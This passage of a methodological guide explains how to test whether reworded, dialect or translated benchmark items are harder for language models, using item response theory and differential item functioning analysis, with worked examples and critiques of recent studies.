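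A tester with a small budget can run two wordings of half the items, which takes about as much compute as one ordinary run. Faghih and colleagues tried this on their results by drawing random subsets. For every model on their four largest benchmarks, at least 95% of the subsets came within five percentage points of the full-data values on three measures: average accuracy, the share of items answered correctly in both wordings, and the share answered correctly in at least one.

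A test of style changes needs to compare them with ordinary paraphrases as well as with repeats of the same prompt. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses both baselines for changes to medical prompts, such as more uncertain or more colourful language. Some changes had a larger effect than repeating the prompt but no larger than a plain paraphrase. If a dialect version flips 25% of the originally correct items and plain paraphrases by the same rewriter flip 23%, the model is sensitive to rewording in general, but there is little evidence of a problem specific to the dialect.

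## Estimating item difficulty and testing for differential item functioning

In addition to counting flips, a tester with answers from many models can estimate how difficult each wording is and check whether a rewording is harder than the original for models that do equally well on other items.

### Item response theory with models as test-takers

*Item response theory* predicts each answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. Psychometricians developed it for human exams, and researchers now apply it to benchmarks, with language models as the test-takers. The data are a table of many models' marks, with a column for each version of an item.

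The simplest form, known as the one-parameter or *Rasch* model, is

P = σ(θ − b)

P is the probability that the model answers correctly, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and b is the version's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, in logits. A model has a 50% chance of answering a version correctly when the version's difficulty equals the model's ability.

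Suppose a model has an ability of 1, and the water-tank question has a difficulty of 0 in its original wording and 0.8 in a dialect wording. The model's chance of a correct answer is σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.37) = 73% on the original and σ(0.2) = 55% on the dialect version. For a much stronger model with an ability of 4, the same difference of 0.8 logits lowers the chance only from 98% to 96%.

The two-parameter form adds a *discrimination*, a, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

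P = σ(a(θ − b))

With a = 2, the 73% in the example rises to 88%, while the chance of a correct answer from a model with an ability of −1 drops from 27% to 12%. When a is low, the curve is nearly flat, and even some high-ability models fail the item, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes. A three-parameter form also allows for lucky guesses, which matter in multiple-choice tests.

The extra parameter often makes little difference to the ranking of models. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) fitted both forms to 166 coding agents' results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The two-parameter form fitted the data better, but the two sets of ability estimates had a correlation of 0.995.

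A program estimates the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that make the observed answers most probable. The probability of each answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, θ − b. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty therefore changes no probability, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. This is harmless within one set of answers, but it becomes a serious problem when the tester fits two sets separately and wants to compare their difficulties.

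### Matching on ability before comparing

Suppose one pool of 60 models answers an item in its original wording and another pool of 60 answers a rewording. On either version, weak models have a 30% chance of success, average models 60% and strong models 90%. If the first pool has 20 models of each kind, about 36 will answer correctly (60%). If the second has 40 weak models, 10 average and 10 strong, only about 27 will (45%). The 15-point gap comes entirely from the different mix of models in the two pools, and the item has no DIF.

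The tester therefore matches the models on ability first, usually by their scores on the other items. Leaving the item under test out of this *rest score* keeps it from affecting its own matching. Both pools need to have answered the other items in the same wording. If the second pool saw only reworded items, a rewording that made every item equally harder would lower its rest scores too, and would look like lower ability instead of DIF.

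DIF is *uniform* if the rewording changes the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount at every level of ability, and *non-uniform* if the change depends on ability. A non-uniform change can reverse direction, as it might for the synonym version of the Maslow question, which could help models that don't know the theory and hinder those that do.

### The Mantel–Haenszel test

The Mantel–Haenszel test sorts the models into ability bands, compares the two versions within each band, and combines the comparisons into one odds ratio. In this invented example, 60 models answered each version, 20 in each of three bands.

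| Ability band | Original: right, wrong | Rewording: right, wrong | Original right × rewording wrong / 40 | Original wrong × rewording right / 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6, 14 | 3, 17 | 2.55 | 1.05 |
| Middle | 12, 8 | 8, 12 | 3.60 | 1.60 |
| High | 18, 2 | 16, 4 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| Sum | | | 7.95 | 3.45 |

The divisor, 40, is the number of models in each band across both pools. The common odds ratio is 7.95/3.45 = 2.30, so at matched ability, the odds of a correct answer are 2.3 times as high on the original as on the rewording. The natural logarithm of 2.30 is 0.83, so the rewording is about 0.83 logits harder.

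The significance test compares the number of correct answers on the original with the number expected if the version made no difference. Each pool would then give half the correct answers in each band, so the expected number on the original is 4.5 + 10 + 17 = 31.5. The actual number is 36, which is 4.5 higher. The variance of this count is 5.66, so with the usual correction for small samples the statistic is (4.5 − 0.5)²/5.66 = 2.8, below the 5% threshold of 3.84. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.97 to 5.5. A sample of 120 models is too small to establish a difference this large on a single item. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 130 models per version.

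The test can also miss differences that change direction with ability. Wallin and Huang (2026), in their review *Differential Item Functioning*, point out that the test suits roughly uniform differences and does not model how they vary with ability. If the numbers of correct answers on the rewording were 9, 12 and 15 instead of 3, 8 and 16, the rewording would help the weakest models and hurt the strongest, but the two sums would both be 6.3 and the odds ratio exactly 1.

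### The logistic regression test

Logistic regression can detect both kinds of DIF. It models the log-odds of a correct answer as

logit P = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

R is the model's rest score, and G is 0 for the original and 1 for the rewording. The coefficient β₁ measures how much the chance of success rises with ability, and the interaction coefficient β₃ measures how the rewording's effect changes with ability. In the second example, β₃ would be negative, because the chance of success rises more slowly with ability on the rewording than on the original. If β₃ is zero, β₂ is the uniform effect of the rewording, which would be about −0.8 in the first example.

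The tester fits the equation three times, first with the rest score alone, then with the version added, and then with the interaction added. If adding the version improves the fit by more than chance would explain, that is evidence of uniform DIF. If adding the interaction improves it further, the DIF is non-uniform. Subtracting the average rest score from R before fitting helps because β₂ otherwise describes the effect at a rest score of zero, and there may be no model with that score.

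Both tests treat the rest score as a measure of ability. Wallin and Huang warn that matching on this score can mislead if several of the other items also have DIF. They also recommend looking at an effect's size as well as its significance, including the difference in predicted probabilities, since the same number of logits can correspond to 18 percentage points for one model and two for another.

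### When the same models answer both versions

Most testers give both versions to the same models rather than to separate pools. The two tests above then treat 60 models as 120 independent ones.

Suppose the counts in the first example came from one set of 60 models, with 36 right on the original and 27 on the rewording. If each model's two answers were unrelated within its ability band, about 16 models would go from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right. But *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that success on one item can still predict success on another at equal ability, because both may depend on another shared factor. This happens even though language models retain nothing between questions. For two wordings of one question, the shared factor is clearly whether the model has learned the relevant fact.

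Each model answers both versions of an item, so the two sets of answers will agree more often than if separate groups of models had answered them. If 11 models go from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, the net loss is nine, and the exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.02. The Mantel–Haenszel test, which ignores the pairing, gives 0.09 for the same totals of right and wrong answers.

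McNemar's test handles one item at a time. A *mixed-effects* regression can analyse all of them together:

logit P = θ(m) − b(i) − d(i) × G + u(m, i)

Here m is the model, i is the item, and b(i) is the difficulty of the original wording. The term d(i) is the extra difficulty of the rewording, so it measures uniform DIF. The term u(m, i) is how much better or worse a model does on an item than its ability predicts, whichever wording it sees. The program treats θ, b and u as random draws from normal distributions and estimates how widely each varies.

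The tester can split d(i) into an average for all items and a deviation for each one. The deviations show which items the rewording has an unusually large effect on. The average could equally well go into the ability term, as a loss of ability on reworded text, and the tester can't choose between these two treatments from the answers alone.

Bulut shows that standard software can fit models of this kind to benchmark data. Bulut models a coding agent's ability as the sum of effects for its language model, its scaffold (the program that supplies tools and prompts) and the particular pair. Each fit to 83,000 results took a few minutes. The pair effects accounted for only 9% of the variance in ability, but leaving them out made the fit significantly worse. Each task had only one wording, so a study of rewording would need to add d(i) and u(m, i). If a model answers each version several times,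 the tester can enter its number of successes instead of a single mark.

### How anchor items create and hide DIF

When separate pools answer different versions, the tester needs to put their results on one scale and can use *anchor items* to do this. The tester assumes that these items are equally difficult in both conditions and attributes any difference in the pools' results on them to ability.

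Wallin and Huang give an example with five items and two groups. On the true scale, the first three items are equally difficult for both groups, and the last two are easier for the second group by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. The table shows what happens if the analyst wrongly chooses item 5 as the only anchor. Positive numbers mean the item is easier for the second group.

| | True scale | Item 5 as anchor |
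|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Item 2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Item 3 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Item 4 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Item 5 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Second group's average ability | 0 | +0.8 |

Treating item 5 as neutral means attributing the second group's success on it to higher ability. The DIF in item 5 then disappears, item 4 looks slightly harder instead of easier, and three sound items look much harder than they are. Both columns predict exactly the same answers, so collecting more data would not reveal the mistake.

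The relative position of two items does not depend on the anchor. Item 5 is 0.2 logits further towards the second group than item 4 in both columns. Comparing two items can therefore show that they have moved relative to each other, but not which one moved.

Testers often start with all the items as anchors, drop those that show DIF, and repeat until the set stops changing, a procedure called *purification*. *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* (Halpin, 2025) reports that purification produces too many false alarms when a moderate share of items, such as a quarter, are biased in the same direction. This is a particular risk with rewording, because a rewriter that makes one question more formal or less clear will probably do the same to many others.

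Unlike translators, testers of rewording can leave a random selection of items in the original wording for both pools and use those items as anchors. Rewording can't have made the anchors harder, because their text is identical in both pools. Testers should also assign models to the pools at random, because an item can still favour one family of models over another.

### Robust scaling

Halpin's method requires no anchors chosen in advance. It treats items with DIF as outliers:

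1. Fit the two-parameter model separately in each group, setting the average ability to 0 in both.
2. For each item, calculate how much the groups would have to differ in ability for that item to have no DIF.
3. Find the value on which most items agree. Items further from it get less weight, and those beyond a cut-off get none.
4. Flag the items with no weight. The cut-off allows for the sampling error in each item's estimate, and the analyst sets it to give the desired rate of false alarms.

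In Wallin and Huang's example, the five items imply ability differences of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. Most of these are 0, so the method would recover the true scale and, with enough data, flag items 4 and 5. An ordinary average would give 0.28 and make all five items look shifted.

The method assumes that fewer than half the items have DIF. If item 3 had also become easier by 0.6, the values would be 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, with a median of 0.6. In an analysis centred on that median, items 3 and 4 would appear unchanged, and items 1 and 2 would appear to have become harder. Halpin acknowledges that the theoretical guarantee is weak even when fewer than half the items are affected, and uses simulations to test how the method performs as that share rises.

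A test of style usually rewords every item in the same way, so most items may well shift in difficulty together. Robust scaling would then treat the shared shift as a difference in ability and flag only the items that depart from it, such as rewordings that are unusually hard. It therefore can't establish that a style has no effect overall. The method also assumes two independent groups, so it does not directly fit a study in which the same models answer both versions.

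### DIF between translations

The largest test of DIF between versions of benchmark items uses translations, which alter an item far more than a paraphrase does. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested 102 models on MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages. They also tested 103 models on 400 Global MMLU questions in seven languages. All the models were open-weight and had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for frontier models.

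They fitted the one-parameter model separately in each language, so they then had to put the difficulties on one scale. For MGSM, they ranked the 250 problems by difficulty in each language and calculated how much each problem's rank varied across languages. They used the quarter whose ranks varied least, 63 problems, as anchors. They then corrected for the average shift in the anchors and tested whether the other 187 problems differed in difficulty from English.

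| Benchmark | Items with significant DIF, average | Range across languages | Average size of shift, all tested items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 48.3% | 34% to 63% | 1.14 logits |
| Global MMLU | 31.8% | 21% to 69% | 1.50 logits |

These are shares of the tested items, not of the whole benchmark. For MGSM, 48.3% of the 187 tested problems is about 90, or 36% of the full 250. The Global MMLU average depends heavily on Swahili, where 69% of tested items had DIF. The average for the other five languages is 24%.

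The anchors were the items that looked most stable in the same data, and choosing them this way relies on several assumptions. Ranks only compare items with one another. If translation into Swahili made every problem harder by one logit, the ranks would not change, and the analysis would show lower ability in Swahili and no DIF. A steady rank also shows little about how far an item has shifted if the items around it have shifted too. Very easy and very hard items may keep their ranks partly because they have less room to move.

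Choosing anchors this way also affects the significance tests, because some items look stable by chance but the tests assume that the anchors are sound. Wallin and Huang warn that tests that ignore this selection do not generally have their stated error rates. Dhar and colleagues also tested the same models in every language and describe no adjustment for this pairing. In an appendix, they call matching on ability across languages "ill-defined" because language itself affects models' overall performance.

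Applying the whole procedure to two random halves of the models, both tested in English, would help estimate how much of the 48.3% could be false alarms, because any DIF it found there would be one. The average shifts are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain all of them. Dhar and colleagues calculate that the average shift among flagged items would change the chance of a correct answer by roughly 38 percentage points for a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty.

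Dhar and colleagues conclude that science questions are more stable across languages than other questions, because their order of difficulty is more consistent. But of the six Global MMLU subject areas, science, technology and mathematics had the highest rate of DIF, at 45%, and the humanities had the lowest, at 24%. These findings can both be true if science questions vary more in difficulty, since large shifts would then change fewer ranks. Science questions could therefore suit someone who wants to reuse a difficulty ranking in another language, but not someone who wants each question to be equally hard in both languages.

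They tested only for shifts in difficulty, so they did not test for non-uniform DIF, which may be common. On MGSM, item discriminations estimated from two random halves of the models had an average correlation of 0.61 within a language, but the correlation between languages was only 0.10. Estimation noise alone does not explain such a large drop.

### DIF between people and chatbots

DIF analysis can also compare groups of test-takers on one fixed wording. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (2026), Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues used it to find exam questions that are unusually easy or hard for chatbots. They had answers from 931 students to a 22-question chemistry test, and from more than 4,800 applicants to the 40-question mathematics section of a university entrance exam. Six chatbots, from GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Pro, each took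 both tests 20 times.

The researchers matched people and chatbots on rest score and applied both tests, requiring a p-value below 0.05 for each. They also required an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in either direction for Mantel–Haenszel and a minimum improvement in fit for logistic regression. They class an odds ratio of 2 or more as large, which would include the 2.30 in the earlier example.

| | Chemistry, 22 items | Entrance exam, 40 items |
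|---|---|---|
| Mantel–Haenszel flags | 17 | 29 |
| Logistic regression flags | 10 | 10 |
| Flagged by both, in opposite directions | 10 | 10 |

In the last row, all 20 items that both tests flagged appear to favour chatbots in one analysis and people in the other. Zeinfeld and colleagues treat this as disagreement between the methods, but a complete reversal looks more like a coding error that swapped the groups in one analysis. The Mantel–Haenszel directions seem wrong, judging by the raw scores on the chemistry test. On question 6, for example, 92% of students and 48% of chatbot runs were correct, yet the Mantel–Haenszel results list it as a chatbot advantage. Comparing a few flagged items with the raw scores is a useful way to check the direction when running these tests.

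The researchers' check for false alarms is worth copying. They replaced the chatbots with random samples of people, repeated the analysis 50 times, and counted the flags. Logistic regression flagged no questions on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, it repeatedly flagged three questions that had almost no correlation with students' scores on the rest of the test. The researchers therefore recommend dropping questions whose correlation with the rest of the test is below 0.2 before testing for DIF.

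They also conclude that Mantel–Haenszel is too noisy to use alone. But by their published counts, it flagged only about 3% of items in each run that used people instead of chatbots, which is less than a 5% threshold allows by chance.

A more serious problem is that 20 runs of one chatbot are not 20 independent test-takers. If GPT-4o misreads a diagram, it may do so in all 20 runs, so one weakness counts as 20 wrong answers. The sample is therefore in some respects closer to six test-takers than to 120. The check with random people can't detect this repetition, because people's answers don't repeat in the same way.

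Two chemistry experts then examined the items flagged by logistic regression. Chatbots did better than students of equal ability on questions that call for consistent application of rules, such as tracking concentration through a series of dilutions. They did worse on questions with diagrams, long calculations or subtle wording. In one question, the phrase "the volumes were measured under the same conditions" is the hint that gas volumes are proportional to amounts of gas. Students scored 78% on it and chatbots 37%. This suggests that the wording matters, but the question also involves calculation, and the experts did not examine unflagged items for the same features. Rewording the hint and comparing scores on both versions would test this more directly.

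### Practical limits

Benchmarks have many items and few test-takers, the reverse of most human exams. If n models each have probability p of answering a version of an item correctly, the standard error of that version's estimated difficulty is roughly 1/√(np(1 − p)) logits, even if the models' abilities are known exactly. If separate pools of n models answer two versions with the same p, the standard error of the difference in difficulty is √2 times larger.

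| Models per version | Chance of success | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50% | 0.82 logits |
| 30 | 50% | 0.52 logits |
| 100 | 50% | 0.28 logits |
| 100 | 95% | 0.65 logits |
| 100 | 98% | 1.01 logits |

With 12 models per version, a shift has to exceed about 1.6 logits to be significant. Some studies fit item response models to this few, including *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), which checks its difficulty estimates by leaving out one model at a time. This check shows whether any single model has a strong influence, but the estimates would agree fairly well anyway because they share 11 of the 12 models. Larger sets are possible, as in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which uses answers from 192 models.

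The choice of software also affects the results. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation tools in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed. Bulut follows the paper's advice to simulate answers from a fitted model and check whether the software recovers the values used to generate them.

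Models also share training data, and many are modified copies of one another. If 100 models fall into ten families of ten, and answers within a family have a correlation of 0.5 at equal ability, the 100 models provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. The tester can account for this by resampling whole families.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, took several such precautions in studying DIF between five model families, including Llama and Qwen. They used at most five models from each owner in each family. They used models from one set of owners to choose the half of the items with the least DIF, then scored other owners' models on those items. On four of five benchmarks, between 31% and 47% of the closest pairs of models from different families changed order, compared with 11% to 25% on random halves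 of the same size. Splitting models by owner would also let a tester choose anchors on some models and test for DIF on others.

Their results also suggest that a single ability score is often too simple to describe a model. Their method selected 128 dimensions of ability to predict answers to MMLU. If a tester matches models on a single overall score, every law question will appear to have DIF when one model family is unusually good at law. This is less of a problem when the same models answer both versions of an item, because a model's strength in law helps it on both.

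Testing many items creates false alarms. If none of 500 rewordings has DIF, a 5% threshold will still flag about 25 of them. Dhar and colleagues limit this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 times its position divided by the number of tests, and flags every item up to that point. With 500 tests and 20 flags, the largest flagged p-value can be at most 0.002, and tests on a small set of models will seldom produce p-values that low.

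Scores near the ceiling provide the least information, as the last rows of the table show. If every model passes both versions, or every model fails both, the data can't show which is harder. In Bulut's data, no agent solved 27 of the 500 tasks, and the two-parameter analysis left them out. Some programs avoid infinite estimates by assuming that difficulties follow a normal distribution, but for items that every model passes or every model fails, that assumption largely determines the estimate.

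Adding weaker models produces more failures and so more precise estimates. But a shift measured mainly on weak models applies to strong ones only if the DIF is uniform, and checking that requires the strong models to fail often enough to measure. Measuring how a dialect affects a frontier model therefore requires harder questions, not just more models. A significant result doesn't establish that the DIF is bias, and Columbia Public Health's *Differential Item Functioning* notes that no statistical method can settle that question unambiguously.

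## Deciding whether a shift is bias, difficulty or something else

Thakur and colleagues reason that if every rewording keeps the same correct answer, only the wording can explain a change in correctness. That is true once a tester has ruled out chance, grading errors and faulty items, but it doesn't establish whether the new text is harder or the models handle it badly. When all the models lose about the same amount on all the items, a tester can't tell from their answers which explanation is right.

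### Why the answers alone can't settle it

We can write the chance P that model m answers item i correctly in version k as

logit P = (θ(m) + λ(m, k)) − (b(i) + δ(i, k))

As before, θ(m) is the model's ability and b(i) is the item's difficulty, both in the original wording. The term λ(m, k) is the change in the model's ability on this kind of reworded text, and δ(i, k) is the difficulty that the rewording adds to the item. Both are zero for the original.

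Suppose a dialect version lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.5 for every model on every item. At least three accounts fit:

| Account | λ, every model | δ, every item | λ − δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The version is harder | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| The models handle the dialect badly | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Some of each | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

All three predict the same answers, because adding one constant to every λ and every δ of a version cancels in the subtraction. More models, items or runs would measure the −0.5 more precisely, but would not show how much of it comes from each term. Anchor items in the original wording don't help either, because they measure the models' ability on the original text, not whether they lose ability on dialect text.

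The constant also cancels when a tester compares two models or two items, so the answers can show that one model lost 0.3 logits more than another, or that one item became harder relative to the rest. Agreement between models is much less informative. When Truong and colleagues' ten models did badly on CoQA with the same rewriting personas, either difficult text or a weakness that all ten shared could have caused it.

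Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010), in *A Different View on DIF*, show how much results can depend on which items the analyst assumes are equally difficult for both groups. In their invented example, primary and secondary pupils take a test with three items: 365 − 277, (4 + 2 × 3) − 7, and a sum of fractions. The difficulty of the subtraction relative to the other two items differs between the groups, but the difference in difficulty between those two items is the same in both. One analyst uses those two as anchors, the items assumed to be equally difficult for both groups, because items with differential item functioning (DIF) are usually a minority. Another uses only the subtraction, because curriculum experts expect both groups to find it easy. The two analyses fit the data equally well, but half of the second group reaches the pass mark in one and only about 10% in the other.

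Bechger and colleagues also compared 12-year-olds who took a 15-item test on a computer with others who took it on paper. The items looked the same in both versions, yet their relative difficulties differed significantly. The items seemed to fall into three main clusters, which had shifted in difficulty relative to one another. Bechger and colleagues conclude that DIF is a property of pairs of items, so a claim that one item has DIF is incomplete until the analyst names the anchor.

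### Fixing the difficulty by assumption

One approach is to assume a value for one of the terms. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested 79 models in English and 13 other languages, and assumed that translation never changes an item's difficulty. This sets every δ to zero, so any difference between languages counts as a difference in ability. On questions that need no local knowledge, the models' estimated ability averaged 0.79 logits lower in the local language than in English. The paper attributes this to weaker proficiency, but translation that made the questions 0.79 logits harder would have produced the same figure.

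Their main result relies less on this assumption. They also asked questions about local culture, calculated the gap between the local language and English for each kind of question, and subtracted one gap from the other. If translation makes both kinds harder in the local language by the same amount, that amount cancels. The difference favoured the local language in 98% of model-language pairs and averaged between 0.68 and 0.95 logits, depending on how much text and data exist in the language. Zhang, Fei and colleagues conclude that models can access local knowledge more easily through the local language.

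However, the two kinds of question were translated in opposite directions. The general questions come from MMLU, so their originals are in English. The cultural questions come from local sources, and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. If a translated text were always 0.35 logits harder than its original, translation would lower the local-language result on general questions and the English result on cultural ones. The two effects would add 0.70 logits to the final difference instead of cancelling. Memorisation would have a similar effect if models had seen the originals in training. The team kept only the cultural questions whose translations got the top rating from native speakers, but the raters were judging meaning and did not assess difficulty.

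Comparisons between models are more reliable. On Chinese questions, the final difference was 1.44 logits for six models developed in China and 0.74 for the others. All the models received the same texts, so a shared translation penalty can't explain the extra 0.70 logits, but greater exposure to Chinese exam questions in training could.

### Comparing losses in logits

Logits are a better unit than percentage points for comparing models' losses. The table shows four invented models on a set of equally hard items.

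| Model | Original | Reworded | Loss in points | Loss in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 10 | 0.54 |
| B | 60% | 47% | 13 | 0.53 |
| C | 80% | 55% | 25 | 1.19 |
| D | 98% | 96% | 2 | 0.71 |

For model A, the loss is ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.70/0.30) = 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54. Model B lost three more points than A but almost the same number of logits, so one shift of about 0.53 describes both. The same shift would have taken model C from 80% to about 70%, but C fell another 15 points, or about 0.65 logits. This extra loss is specific to C, but its cause is unknown. C could have memorised more of the originals or refused more of the reworded questions.

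Model D's score fell by only two percentage points, but its drop in logits was larger than A's or B's. Its wrong answers rose from 10 to 20 out of 500, and ten faulty rewordings could account for the whole increase. When a score is close to 100%, a few bad items can look like a serious loss of ability on the logit scale.

Real items vary in difficulty, so converting an average score to logits is only approximate. Suppose a model has a 98% chance of answering correctly on half the items and a 62% chance on the rest, for an average of 80%. A loss of 0.53 logits on every item lowers that average to about 73%, but converting the two averages to logits gives a loss of only 0.40. A mixed-effects regression largely avoids this problem.

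### How many broken items would explain the MMLU drop?

Kostić and colleagues replaced words in MMLU with synonyms and concluded that models rely more on surface word patterns than on abstract linguistic competence. A simpler explanation is that the synonyms made some items unanswerable, and their published scores allow a rough test of this.

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that can only guess gets 25% right. If rewording makes a share q of the items unanswerable, and these items were about as hard as the rest, a model loses

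q × (original accuracy − 25%)

The share of broken items needed to explain each model's loss is therefore the loss divided by (original accuracy − 25%). The last column below is a calculation from published figures, which Kostić and colleagues do not report themselves.

| Model | Original accuracy | Loss with synonyms | Broken share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 85.5% | 9.4 points | 16% |
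| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.7% | 8.3 points | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 69.9% | 7.8 points | 17% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 69.6% | 10.2 points | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 9.7 points | 24% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.2% | 5.7 points | 18% |

For the 11 models that originally scored above 75%, the share is between 15% and 18%, so broken items could explain nearly all of their losses. Broken items could also explain why larger models tended to lose more, since a model that was already guessing on an item does no worse when the item breaks. An equal increase in difficulty for all models fits the results less well. Qwen3-235B lost about 0.62 logits and Gemma-3-4B only 0.23. To lose 0.62, Gemma would have had to drop 15 points instead of 5.7.

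Broken items don't explain all of the drop in scores. GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-5 Nano had almost the same original score, but GPT-5 Nano lost 2.4 points more on the same reworded questions. That difference is probably too large to be chance on a benchmark of this size, which suggests that some of the drop is specific to the model.

Memorised wording is another possible explanation. Larger models tend to remember more of their training text, so their scores would also drop more when familiar wording is removed. The average scores can't distinguish this effect from that of broken items.

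A 16% share of broken items would be high. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) matched 5,984 original MMLU items with an earlier re-annotation, which had flagged 374 of them (6.25%) as mislabelled. The flagged items had an average estimated difficulty of 1.86 logits, compared with −0.10 for the others, so a wrong answer key can look like a hard question in the responses.

Some evidence also suggests that rewriters can do much better than this. In *Adaptive Distraction* (2025), student reviewers checked 200 MMLU questions that GPT-4o-mini had altered in a different way. They judged that 93.5% kept their meaning and 98.5% kept their answer. If the synonym versions were equally sound, broken items would account for about 0.9 to 3.9 points of Qwen3-235B's 9.4-point drop. But the reviewers studied computer science, and might not notice if a rewriter had replaced a term from law or psychology.

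Counting the unanswerable items directly would not require a large sample. If people who know the subjects read 300 randomly chosen synonym versions and found 16% unanswerable, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way.

### What has to be true before a drop counts as bias

A drop is bias in the measurement sense only if several other things are true, and each needs its own check.

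| What has to be true | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Both versions ask the same thing | Subject experts read a random sample without seeing the models' answers |
| Both are equally hard for the people the test is meant to represent | People from that population answer both versions |
| Grading treats both alike | People mark replies to each version, and the tester counts refusals separately |
| The model has no memorised advantage on the original | The model answers fresh, unpublished items in both wordings |
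| The style itself causes the drop, not rewriting in general | The tester adds plain paraphrases and rewrites of rewrites |
| The style is irrelevant to what the benchmark tests | The tester states the benchmark's purpose before seeing the results |

Checking the replies takes the least work and can change the conclusion. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) in 13 ways, such as distorting the syntax. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% of its accuracy on average, while other closed models generally did well. The replies showed that it had refused a disproportionate number of the altered problems, so the drop is not evidence of weak mathematics.

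### Using people to measure difficulty

Results from people can be used to set how much harder a version is, which the models' answers alone can't determine. Suppose the models lose 0.53 logits on a dialect version, and people who speak the dialect lose 0.10. If the tester takes the human loss as the version's extra difficulty, they can attribute the other 0.43 to the models. This is still a convention, because it defines difficulty by how hard a version is for people, but it is reasonable for a test of skills that people have.

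Half of the people should see each version of an item, and nobody should see both, since people remember questions. The sample doesn't have to be very large. If 80 people each answer 20 original and 20 dialect items, with about 80% correct, the margin of error on the difference between versions is roughly ±3 points, or ±0.17 logits. Differences between people and items could widen it. With that margin, the models' share of the shift in the example would be between about 0.26 and 0.60 logits.

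Without human results, an ordinary difficulty is easy to mistake for a flaw in the models. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tested 142 people and 46 models on short everyday problems. In one, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader must choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. In another, the soup is on the table, where it will cool. People scored 92% on problems like the first and 79% on problems like the second, and models also scored lower on the second kind. People in a second group tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same problem again, so the mistakes were not just carelessness.

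The correct answer changes within each of these pairs, so they are not paraphrases, but they show that a one-word edit can make a problem harder for people too. The human standard may also be less suitable for the strongest models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, against 71% for people, and the two models' errors were less like human errors than some weaker models' errors were.

Human scores also depend on the test conditions. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025), people were 73% accurate when they could not look back at a statement while answering a question about it. An earlier study, which probably let them look back, had reported 90%. GPT-4 scored 81%, which is better than people did in the 2025 study but worse than they did in the earlier one. Comparing people's scores on two versions is safer than comparing people with models, provided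 people take both versions under the same conditions. Even then, a ban on rereading could lower scores more on the longer version.

A model can also be too stable, giving similar answers even when rewording changes the meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) collected moral ratings of scenarios before and after rewording. The correlation between people's two sets of ratings was only 0.54, while those for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much higher. If people were responding to a real difference in meaning, the models' ratings should have changed more. People's answers can therefore reveal paraphrases that change the meaning, as well as ones that are harder.

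### Testing for memorised wording

A model that saw the original questions in training can lose points on any rewording, even one that people find just as easy. Questions that no model has seen provide the clearest check, as long as they are as hard as the originals.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built such a set for GSM8K. Human writers produced GSM1k, 1,205 unpublished problems with a similar number of solution steps and similar answer sizes. The team then checked the match in three ways:

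- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones.
- Two models from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets.

The timed test is the most relevant to difficulty, but it is small. The difference of 0.29 problems is uncertain by about 0.8 in either direction, if we treat the two sets of results as independent. The old models' results are also weak evidence, because those models probably solved very few problems in either set.

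Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, with consistent drops in the Phi and Mistral families, while the leading models of mid-2024 lost little or nothing. We can establish differences between models from their answers, and this one is hard to explain by difficulty alone. Models that were more likely to generate the GSM8K text also tended to have larger drops (squared rank correlation 0.36), as we would expect if they had memorised some of it. But memorisation didn't replace skill, since Phi-2 lost 6% and still solved more than half of the new problems.

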